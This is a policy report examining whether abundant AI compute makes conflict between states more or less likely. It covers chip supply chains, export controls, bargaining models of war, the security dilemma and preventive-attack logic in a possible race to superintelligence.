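# Does compute abundance reduce or increase the risk of conflict over AI?

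## What compute, abundance and conflict mean here

In September 2024, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman posted an essay called "The Intelligence Age". Most of it forecasts prosperity, but Altman also warns that unless people build enough infrastructure, AI will be "a very limited resource that wars get fought ..." and mostly a tool for the rich. His remedy, which Axios quoted in *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, is to lower the cost of compute and make it abundant, which takes a lot of energy and chips. The question here is whether building far more compute would make states less likely to fight over AI.

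Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. People who disagree about Altman's claim often mean different things by "abundance", and sometimes by "conflict", so the claim can't be tested against evidence until both terms are defined.

### How compute is made

Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The designers then send a factory, or fab, files that describe the chip's physical layout in detail. The Californian company Nvidia dominates chip design. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* puts its share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 per cent. That share looks smaller once one counts the chips that Google designs for its own data centres. Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about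 three quarters of that runs on its own chips, according to *Who owns the world's compute?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Google's chips therefore provide nearly a fifth of all the compute sold in that period.

The fab builds the layout on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. One company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes almost every AI chip, and most of its fabs are in Taiwan. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including simple chips, reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) lists the next two firms as Samsung of South Korea, with 5.9 per cent, and SMIC of China, with 5.4 per cent.

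TSMC depends in turn on a Dutch company, ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. Nobody can make the most advanced chips without these machines. Their supply is an extreme example of a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can cut others off.

The memory in an AI chip comes from other suppliers. The chip needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Three companies make these stacks. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts second-quarter revenue shares at 50 per cent for SK hynix and 33 for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18 for the American firm Micron (the estimates add up to 101). By October the investment bank Bernstein estimated that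 Samsung had moved ahead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of sales to SK hynix's $7.6 billion, as Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip and the part in shortest supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that it made up about two thirds of the component bill by the end of 2025. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a single package, a step that held up chip production in late 2024 and early 2025.

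Finished chips go into servers, and servers into data centres. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares to the power needs of roughly 1.5 million American homes. All the world's AI chips drew over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

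The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15 and the European Union 5, according to IAPS, which uses figures from 2025. The largest single site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, according to a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Electricity is less concentrated. Every large country generates its own, and the usual difficulty for data centre builders is getting enough of it in one place.

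### How far compute resembles oil

IAPS compares compute with oil and steel, and the comparison fits in several ways. Compute is useful to both armies and economies, and it is scarce because buyers want more leading chips than the industry can make. A few states can also control who gets it. The United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, and it now uses export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it, to keep the best AI chips and chipmaking tools from China. These controls are imperfect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. But far fewer firms can make leading AI chips than can pump oil, so compute is, if anything, easier to control.

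The differences between oil and chips matter more for the risk of war. An army that captures an oilfield gets the oil, but an army that captures a chip fab still needs foreign parts, foreign materials and people who know how to run the machines. ASML may also be able to turn the machines off. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, cites reports from May 2024 that the company builds a remote kill switch into its extreme ultraviolet machines, and says the Netherlands has tested the idea in simulated invasions of Taiwan. These obstacles reduce what a state would gain by seizing a fab, but they don't protect the fab from a state that only wants to deny it to a rival.

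A stockpile of chips also becomes outdated faster than a stockpile of oil, which stays useful for years. Nvidia's H100 was a leading AI chip in 2023, but by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder. A state that leads in compute therefore has to keep buying chips to stay ahead.

Unlike oil, compute can be rented and used from a distance. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. So the chips, the company that owns them and the people who use them can be in three different countries. A government with no data centres may have plenty of compute, but it would lose access if the owner or the owner's government ended the lease.

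### Three meanings of abundance

Compute abundance can mean more compute in total, a lower price for a given capability, or more independent owners. To see how much these can differ, suppose the world has 100 AI chips, of which one state owns 80 and its rival 20.

- The larger state builds another 100. The total has doubled, there are still two owners, and the rival's share has dropped from 20 per cent to 10.
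- A programmer finds a way to do the same work with a tenth of the computing. Every task now costs a tenth as much, and nobody has built or sold a chip.
- The larger state sells ten chips to each of three neighbours. The world has five owners instead of two, and exactly as much compute as before.

Something like the first and second cases has been happening at the same time. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's AI compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Ownership of that capacity has, if anything, become more concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63 per cent of it in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's ownership data.

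Meanwhile, the price of a given AI capability has fallen sharply. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that at the start of 2025 an AI model could score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for four hundredths of a cent. They also found that this price falls six times faster than the price of compute, which suggests that better models account for much of the saving. The best hardware, however, has become more expensive. IAPS reports that a flagship Nvidia chip cost three times as much, after inflation,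 as its counterpart five years earlier, though the newer chip does far more work. A state that wants the best chips therefore faces a rising price, while a state content with last year's capability pays very little.

Altman combines two of these meanings when he proposes making compute both cheap and plentiful. His worry that AI could become a tool for rich people is about ownership and access, and neither more compute nor a lower price guarantees those.

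### Levels of conflict

In this report, conflict means hostile action between states, at any of four levels. The mildest is economic coercion, in which one state withholds goods, licences or market access to weaken another or change its policy. Chips have long been involved in economic coercion. *The Endless Chip War* (Kumar, 2026) cites the American denial of chip technology to the Soviet Union and the American trade pressure that set back Japan's chipmakers in the mid-1980s.

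Sabotage is covert damage, for example malicious code that wrecks a data centre's cooling system while its author denies responsibility. A limited strike is an open use of force against chosen targets, with no attempt to defeat the other state outright. In July 1940 the Royal Navy attacked the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria so that Germany could not take the ships. France had been Britain's ally until weeks earlier. Kumar recounts the attack because American planners now discuss it as a model, and a US Army journal has published a proposal to bomb TSMC's fabs if China invades Taiwan. Great-power war is the most severe form of conflict. One example would be a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that drew in the United States, which governments and think tanks in all three places rehearse in war games.

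One level of conflict can rise while another falls. A state that builds its own chip industry is less vulnerable to an embargo, but the new plants may alarm a rival enough to sabotage them. Altman wrote about wars, but the recorded hostility over chips has so far been mostly coercion. Applying a finding about coercion to war requires further argument.

### Why a valuable prize is not enough for war

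In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that a thing's scarcity and value explain less than they appear to about why states fight over it. War destroys lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the stakes the war would produce.

His example is two parties who must split $100. Either can choose to fight instead, at a cost of $20 to each, for an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting. In general, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and war would cost them fractions a and b of the stake, respectively. If neither state likes risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. That range is a + b wide, so a deal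 exists as long as war costs anything.

The costs in this formula are relative to the stake, and here Altman's claim finds some support. Raise the prize to $1,000 and leave the cost of fighting at $20. War is now worth $480 to each side, and the acceptable splits run only from $480 to $520. The room for a deal has shrunk from 40 per cent of the prize to 4 per cent, so a small misjudgement is enough to put an offer outside it. If more supply really does make compute less valuable to seize, it widens that room again. But a valuable prize by itself never closes it. Something else has to prevent the states from finding the deal or from trusting it, and Fearon considers three candidates:

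- **Private information.** Each side knows its own strength and has reason to misstate it: in 1904 Russia underrated Japan's army, and Japan could not prove its strength without giving away how it meant to fight.
- **Commitment problems.** A state cannot credibly promise not to exploit power it will have later: in 1914 Germany feared a stronger Russia, and no Russian pledge of future restraint would have been worth much.
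- **Indivisible stakes.** Some things seem impossible to share: only one prince could sit on the Spanish throne, the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870.

Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of these, because states can usually pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns. It looks even weaker for compute, at least while the dispute is about chips, which governments can divide between them or rent by the hour. Commitment is a more convincing explanation. Fearon observes that the things states bargain over are often sources of power, so a concession today weakens the side that makes it in later negotiations. In 1939 Finland refused to give up a few small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. Conceding compute would carry the same risk if compute brings military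 or economic strength. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's framework to a race for superintelligent AI and also puts most weight on commitment.

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given crisis ends in fighting is close to a coin toss. We can therefore ask whether abundance makes the obstacles to a deal larger or smaller, but we should not expect to predict from the answer which crisis will turn into a war.

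There are three positions on whether abundant compute reduces the risk of conflict. Altman and those who agree with him think more supply makes compute less valuable to win, which leaves less reason to fight. Their opponents reply that states want to be ahead of one another, that more supply cannot put both sides ahead, and that a rapid build-up may frighten a rival into acting early. Others think the quantity matters less than who holds the compute and where it is located. Much of the disagreement is factual and depends on six questions. Does more supply make compute less worth fighting over, or does demand grow fast enough to keep it just as valuable? Have states gone to war over scarce energy? Does economic coercion stop when a new supplier appears? Do arms build-ups lead to war, or only accompany the disputes that do? Does cheap AI capability help attackers more than defenders? Does a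 chip plant or data centre deter attacks on the country where it is located, or invite them?

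## The case that abundance reduces conflict

Altman devoted one sentence of "The Intelligence Age" to war, and he did not explain how a shortage of compute would cause one. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the passage was the essay's real substance, though Altman had buried it. In the essay, Altman also wanted to put AI into the hands of as many people as possible. He repeats that aim in later statements but does not mention war, so anyone who wants to test the claim that abundant compute promotes peace has to work out the reasoning.

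### From war to price

A year later, in *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman proposed a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. This time he argued that scarcity would force a choice between good causes. Ten gigawatts might be enough to find a cure for cancer or to give every student on earth a tutor, but a world short of compute would have to pick one.

In March 2026, at an infrastructure summit held by the asset manager BlackRock in Washington, Altman promised to "flood the market" and make intelligence "too cheap to meter", according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. He had told Axios in 2024 that "too cheap to meter" was an aspiration, not a literal forecast. At the summit he said a shortage would either raise the price until AI went mostly to rich people or leave central planners deciding who got it, and he no longer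 listed war among the consequences.

OpenAI's fullest definition of abundance is in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), by its finance chief, Sarah Friar. She defines it as AI that keeps getting more capable, more affordable and more valuable to its users. She doesn't mention war, and her examples are commercial, such as the 80 per cent price cut OpenAI made to one of its models, GPT-5.6 Luna, the day before the paper came out.

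These speakers all sell products that need a lot of compute. Altman said in "Abundant Intelligence" that more compute means more revenue, and at BlackRock he described AI as a utility that people would buy from OpenAI on a meter. Friar calls abundance part of the company's "economic engine". She also says that OpenAI aims to match its capacity to credible demand rather than build as much as possible, which is hard to reconcile with flooding the market. These are good reasons not to accept the claim about war on the speakers' authority, though they don't make it false.

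OpenAI has also used the opposite argument. *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), its set of proposals for American policy, presents the build-out as "a fierce competition between two very different political and economic systems". It points out that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, a third of total US capacity, and calls the difference the "Electron Gap". A reader would conclude that America should build to stay ahead of China.

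At least one prominent figure outside OpenAI also hopes that abundance will bring peace. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects conflicts over scarce resources to fade as AI makes clean energy free, according to a profile in Time, and he was still predicting "radical abundance" in an interview with Fortune (2026). But Hassabis is talking about what AI might help people produce, while Altman's warning was about AI itself. Fusion power could end conflicts over oil without making governments any less keen to control chips.

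### A cheap good is not worth seizing

The simplest reason to expect abundance to reduce conflict is that no sensible state would spend more to capture something than to buy or build it. The replacement cost therefore limits the prize value, which is what a state would gain by capturing it. A state that somehow captured a one-gigawatt data centre undamaged would gain roughly the $38 billion it costs to build one, plus the time saved on construction. If the same capability later costs a tenth as much, the most an attacker can gain falls to $3.8 billion, but it would still spend as much on soldiers and ships and face the same retaliation. In Fearon's model, a war that costs more relative to the stake leaves more room for a peaceful deal.

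Cheap replacement also weakens the motive to destroy a rival's compute, because a strike causes only a short delay if the victim can rebuild in a few months for little money. The motive is plausible. In October 2026, Altman described to OpenAI employees an endgame in which one firm "melts everyone else's GPUs" (its rivals' AI chips), according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

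This reasoning holds only if the would-be attacker can buy at the lower price. A lower list price doesn't help a Chinese company that American export controls bar from buying Nvidia's best chips. The relevant price for China is the cost of making an equivalent chip at home or smuggling one in. The price also has to fall for the best chips, which governments restrict and which have become more expensive. And if states respond to a tenfold fall in price by wanting ten times as much compute, the whole stock is worth as much as before.

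### States that can build need not take

A second reason is that a state that can produce its own compute has no need to take anyone else's, and a foreign supplier can't change its policy by threatening to cut it off. OpenAI makes this case for the United States in *Electrons Are Destiny*, warning that a war, a blockade or economic coercion in East Asia would stall American AI development. The company therefore wants the government to guarantee loans to AI companies that buy American-made chips, so that investors in new fabs can count on customers. When the interviewer at BlackRock asked where the United States was most vulnerable, Altman first named its dependence on global supply chains and said he couldn't overstate how much that scared him.

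This argument depends on a wider spread of producers, not just more compute. Another hundred data centres in Texas would not help a country that has none, and would not make the United States less dependent on Taiwan if TSMC still made all the chips in them.

The build-out may also make some things scarcer before it makes compute plentiful. In a proposal whose heading begins "US First-In-Line", OpenAI asks the US government to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it prioritise chosen orders, so that AI projects can get gas turbines, transformers and switchgear on time. Buyers around the world already wait several years for large transformers, so giving American buyers priority probably means others will wait longer. Memory chips have caused a similar dispute with consumers. TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments* reports that after a backlash in November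 2026, Altman said he wanted the world to have "tons of memory" outside AI data centres too.

The new supply also may not last. In the same month, Altman warned that many hardware suppliers were planning around the same few buyers (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). If a couple of those buyers cut their orders, a fab that a government had backed for the sake of independence could lose most of its customers.

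A deeper problem with self-sufficiency is that it makes states less dependent on each other, and that dependence may help keep the peace. In *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986), the political scientist Richard Rosecrance contrasted states that seek land and self-sufficiency with states that specialise and trade. Japan and West Germany became rich after 1945 by buying the raw materials and winning the export markets that their predecessors had tried to secure by conquest. On this view, peace comes from needing other countries and being able to rely on them. A state with its own complete chip industry has less reason to attack a supplier, but it also loses less by cutting ties with one. Anyone who expects abundance to bring peace has to decide whether peace will come from independence or from trade, because a policy that increases one tends to reduce the other.

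### Richer states have more to lose

The third reason, which has the most research behind it, is that countries have more to lose in a war and less to win if abundant compute makes them richer. The British writer Norman Angell argued before 1914 that conquest was no longer profitable in a modern economy. Critics have usually cited the First World War against him ever since, although he had said that war would be futile, not that it was impossible.

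Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, gave the idea a modern form by arguing that economic development, free markets and similar national interests each make states less likely to fight. Development matters because an invader can take land, ore or grain, but the wealth of an advanced economy lies largely in what people know and how they work together, and those people may flee or refuse to cooperate. When financial markets are open, threatening war frightens investors, so a leader who does it anyway shows a rival that the threat is serious. That helps with private information, one of the obstacles to a deal that Fearon identified. Governments with similar interests also have less to argue about.

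Gartzke tested this on pairs of states, year by year. He examined whether militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war, were related to the two states' level of development, their financial openness on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) measure, the similarity of their interests, and whether both were democracies. Development, financial openness and similar interests were all associated with fewer disputes. Once he accounted for them, democracy no longer seemed to matter. This directly challenged the "democratic peace", the well-known finding that democracies rarely fight each other.

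Dafoe (2011) made the main reply to Gartzke in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, finding that Gartzke's challenge rested on three choices. The sample left out certain communist countries and every year before 1966, the model included controls for region, and Gartzke had specified the controls for time incorrectly. Dafoe judged that the democratic peace remained one of the most robust associations in the study of international relations. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* later estimated how strongly a third factor would have to be related to democracy to explain the association away. Financial openness was related strongly enough only for disputes in the 1980s, and the 1950s could not be checked because the IMF data for that decade are missing.

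Both replies are mainly about whether capitalism can replace democracy as the explanation for peace. The argument from abundance depends only on wealth and open markets having some calming effect of their own, and the critics have not shown that they have none. Dafoe's point about the missing communist countries is a bigger problem for the argument. The rivalry over compute is between a market democracy and a state run by a communist party, so a sample that leaves out some of the most similar pairs is a poor guide to it. Gartzke also measured national development, not chips, so his result applies to compute only to the extent that compute makes both rivals richer.

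It's also unclear whether the point about knowledge applies to AI. Altman told the BlackRock audience that the scientific principles of AI would soon be common knowledge and would "fit on a T-shirt". He expected companies to differ most in "who has the infrastructure and how much of it". If he is right, the advantage will come less from knowledge and more from data centers, which armies could at least try to capture or destroy, as they could older kinds of wealth. The knowledge inside a trained model is also portable, because training produces what Altman called "really just a file of numbers". A spy can copy that file without a war, but whoever steals it still needs compute to run it.

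### How much depends on satiable wants

A richer world gives states more to lose from conflict, but also more to win. A small example shows when the potential losses matter more. Two states can divide resources R equally or fight, with each having an even chance of getting everything or nothing. The example leaves out the damage from fighting for now, to isolate the effect of wealth.

Suppose first that a state with x units of resources gets utility ln(1+x), so each extra unit adds less than the last. With R = 2, an equal split gives each state one unit and a utility of ln 2, or 0.69. Fighting gives each state an even chance of ln 3 or zero, which averages 0.55, so peace is better by 0.14. With R = 200, the split gives 4.62 and fighting averages 2.65, so peace is better by 1.96.

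If every unit is worth as much to the state as the first, its utility from x units is x. An equal split of 200 is then worth 100, and so is an even chance of getting all 200. Peace has no advantage over fighting, and the same is true when R = 2, so a hundredfold increase in resources does not make peace more attractive.

| Utility | R | Equal split | Fight | Advantage of peace | Smallest share a state prefers to fighting |
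|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1+x) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 37% |
| ln(1+x) | 200 | 4.62 | 2.65 | 1.96 | 7% |
| x | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| x | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

The last column gives the result in terms of bargaining. With logarithmic utility and R = 200, a state that already has 100 units would gain only 0.69 by winning the rest and would lose 4.62 by losing what it has. It would therefore accept as little as 7 per cent of the total to avoid a fight, and almost any division leaves both sides better off than war. When each additional unit is worth less than the last, a larger total makes a deal easier to find. The earlier illustration of Fearon's model showed the opposite because the two parties valued every dollar equally and the cost of fighting stayed the same when the prize grew tenfold.

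Abundance widens the range of deals that states would accept only if their satisfaction levels off fast enough as they get richer. A square-root utility function does not level off fast enough. Each unit adds less than the one before, but a state would still refuse any share under 25 per cent whether R is 2 or 200. The argument therefore holds only for states whose wants compute can largely satisfy.

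Even then, the terms of peace may be unequal. A bolder rival can win large concessions from a state that would settle for 7 per cent to avoid war. Abundance could make war less likely and still leave plenty of room for economic coercion, because a government with a great deal to lose could give in to repeated threats.

Demand for some uses of compute probably does level off, since a country needs only so many tutors for its children and so many medical scans read. Demand for other uses, such as weapons research or code-breaking, may not, because a government may care less about how much compute it has than about having more than its rival. The people who promise abundance don't expect demand to level off soon. Altman wrote in "Abundant Intelligence" that almost everyone would want more AI working for them, and he told the BlackRock audience that customers would someday spend billions of dollars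 on a single problem. Those forecasts help OpenAI raise money for data centres, but more compute does least to prevent conflict when demand keeps growing in the way they describe.

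## The case that abundance sharpens rivalry between states

More compute can make every state richer, but only one of two rivals can be ahead. A government that wants to be ahead of its rival will therefore keep wanting more compute for as long as the rival keeps buying it, however much they both have. Supporters of this argument, which is the main reply to Altman, use "abundance" to mean more compute in total, and the conflicts they have in mind range from sabotage to great-power war.

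### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a British officer who considered in 1903 whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would be safer if only it built one, and much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without becoming safer. The officer favoured building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would. OpenAI's warning about an "Electron Gap" with China similarly treats China's new power stations as a reason to build American ones.

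Political scientists call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe. People can bar their windows without alarming their neighbors, but states often can't protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any navy that large could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Other countries had reason to worry about it whatever the British intended.

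The dilemma is worse for a state that would lose a lot by trusting its rival wrongly. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, but supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe. People now disagree about AI in much the same way.

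### Ratio and gap

Suppose one state has 10 units of compute and its rival has 5, and both stocks then grow tenfold, to 100 and 50. The ratio is still two to one, but the gap has grown from 5 units to 50. Whether the rival is now in more danger depends on how compute turns into power.

If the two sides use their compute directly against each other, the outcome may depend on each one's share of the total. If the larger state has compute x, its rival has y, and the larger state's chance of winning equals its share, x/(x + y), that chance is two in three both before and after the growth. The gap matters more if the larger state can match everything its rival does and then use whatever is left over. If its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−0.1(x − y))), which depends only on the difference, that chance rises from 62 per cent to 99, although both states grew at the same rate. The figure of 0.1 is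 arbitrary, but the chance would rise with any positive number.

Governments have argued over ratios before. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 per cent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans insisted on 60. A Japanese spokesman said the lower ratio would make an American attack possible. Because the dispute was about relative strength, letting both countries build more cruisers would not have settled it.

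Some capabilities may instead require a fixed amount of compute. If a decisive training run takes 60 units, neither state can do it at first, and after the tenfold growth only the larger one can. Fast growth is reassuring in one way, because it shortens the time that only the leader has the capability. If both states' compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI found the world total growing, a state with half as much reaches any given level about nine months after the leader. At 1.3-fold a year, it would take more than two and a half years. Nine months could still be too long if the leader uses that time to pull further ahead.

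### Why data centres do not reassure

Jervis argued that the security dilemma almost disappears when outsiders can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. A line of forts, for example, is recognisably defensive because it can shelter an army but can't occupy territory. If the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other, and they get a warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons.

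Jervis observed that a new transport link alarms other states more if it has no commercial value, since only an army could want it. A data centre's commercial value offers rivals very little reassurance, because the same chips can be used to serve paying customers and design weapons on the same day. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that analysts can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but find it much harder to learn which algorithms it runs.

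The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is harder for AI than for nuclear technology. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, they write, but military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Their contribution appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that the American think tank RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania.

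Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms humans at almost every mental task. They think a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the rest of the economy. But the American companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and a commercial build-out makes a secret project easier to hide. An enormous data centre attracts much less attention when there are a hundred in the world than when there are three.

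### Why a declining state might attack first

A security dilemma may lead only to a long and expensive race. Explaining a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger, also requires the commitment problem that Fearon identified.

In a simple example, two states divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight a war now, the winner takes both prizes, and each side loses 0.1 from the fighting. One state is rising and the other is declining. The rising state's chance of winning a war is 0.2 now but will be 0.7 next year.

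1. If it fights now, it has a 0.8 chance of winning both prizes. That is worth 1.6, less the 0.1 cost of war, or 1.5.
2. If it waits, the best the rising state can offer is the whole of this year's prize, worth 1.
3. Next year the declining state would have only a 0.3 chance of winning a war, so fighting would be worth 0.2 after costs. The rising state will offer it that much and no more.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, and the declining state attacks.

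| Rising state's chance next year | Fight now | Wait: this year | Wait: next year | Wait: total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | Attack |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Peace |

In this example, the states go to war once the rising state's later chance of winning passes 0.4, even though both know everything in the table and both lose by fighting. War leaves the declining state with 1.5 and the rising state with 0.3, so both would do better with a division of 1.6 and 0.4. The rising state would gladly promise to accept 0.4, but nobody would believe it, because next year it could get 0.6 by going to war.

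The declining state in this model fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even though it doesn't expect the rival to invade. With AI, a government might fear years of concessions on trade, territory and technology to a rival that never attacks.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism works under many bargaining rules. War follows when the amount the rising state can secure by force grows within one period by more than the two states would save by avoiding war. In the example, that amount grows by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, while peace saves 0.2. Powell stresses shifts that are large and rapid because a large shift spread over many years may never meet this condition in any single year.

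In Powell's version, the risk of war also depends heavily on how much a war would destroy. If war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, patient states fight only when the shift in the chance of winning exceeds d/(1 − d). The shift must exceed about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, and 50 points if it would destroy a third. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. This is somewhat reassuring where both sides have nuclear weapons and expect a war to become nuclear. But sabotage destroys little, so it might seem worthwhile for a much smaller shift.

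### Smooth growth or a sudden jump

Chips can be both a prize and a source of power. Powell discusses a later model by Fearon of this kind of prize, in which two states bargain over land that also helps its owner win wars. If each small piece of land changes the military odds only slightly, the states never fight, and the weaker one gives up land a little at a time. War becomes possible when a small concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds a lot. Powell adds that if war does lasting damage, the shift must be fairly large for war to be possible.

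Governments can divide compute into very small pieces. If military power grows smoothly with compute, a rising state and a declining one have many opportunities to adjust their bargain, and a build-out need not lead to war. If power jumps once somebody builds a superintelligent system, the two states can't adjust in small steps, and war is more likely. Much of the disagreement about AI and war is about which of these is true.

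Fearon noticed that a rising state can also avoid conflict by giving away some of its new strength. In the classical balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains to compensate. This would work well with compute, since the leader could sell or rent out chips. American export controls do the opposite by keeping the best chips from the state with the most reason to fear falling behind.

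Powell also describes how a state may attack even without a shift in power, because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than removing the threat. Continually replacing outdated AI chips could be such a cost, and cheaper compute reduces it only if the rival doesn't spend its own savings on a larger build-up.

The motive these models describe seems rarely to have caused war by itself. Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 made its leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon notes that they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He therefore doubts that preventive logic alone caused the war.

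### When one rival gets the technology first

In the two-year example, everyone knows exactly when power will shift. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, studied the more realistic case in which the timing is unpredictable. One state has a new weapon, and in every period its rival has some chance of acquiring it. The owner has to decide whether to fight while its monopoly lasts.

Suppose the owner has a 0.9 chance of winning a war today but would have only a 0.5 chance once the rival has the weapon. War costs each side 0.1 in every period, and both value each period at 90 per cent of the one before. In Bas and Coe's formula, the owner attacks if the rival has more than about an 11 per cent chance of getting the weapon in the next period. If the owner's chance of winning would fall only to 0.7, it never attacks, because the 0.2 loss of power is no greater than the two sides' combined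 cost of war.

Cheap capability makes it more likely that a follower will soon catch up, and in this model that prospect gives a leader a reason to strike.

Bas and Coe found that an owner may also wait too long. When the rival's chances improve over time, the owner prefers to put off war until the danger is close, and the rival may succeed sooner than expected. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a note to himself about getting plenty of atomic bombs and said to "drop one on Stalin". The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. Other accounts emphasise that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral objections to it. Bas and Coe think American leaders also held back because they expected the Soviet programme to take much longer.

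Bas and Coe apply the model to older weapons too. In the early nineteenth century, European ships brought muskets to some Maori tribes before others, and the tribes that had them tried to destroy or enslave those that didn't. Bas and Coe argue that the attackers wanted to strike before their neighbours could arm. The model also allows for war before anyone has the new weapon, if one side expects to be at a disadvantage once it arrives. They see signs of this in the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel's nuclear programme was still unfinished, though they acknowledge that historians dispute that reading.

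Bas and Coe's results complicate the usual advice that rivals should be open with each other. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives is the main danger, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. But in Bas and Coe's model, a leader that can fully observe its rival's progress knows when the rival is one step from success, which is when the leader has the strongest reason to attack. Concealment protects the rival, at least for a while. Openness seems more likely to help when it shows that a breakthrough is far away.

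### The race to superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman argue against a United States race for superintelligence on the grounds that it could provoke a preventive attack. For the sake of argument, they accept race advocates' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip plants less dangerous than letting the project finish.

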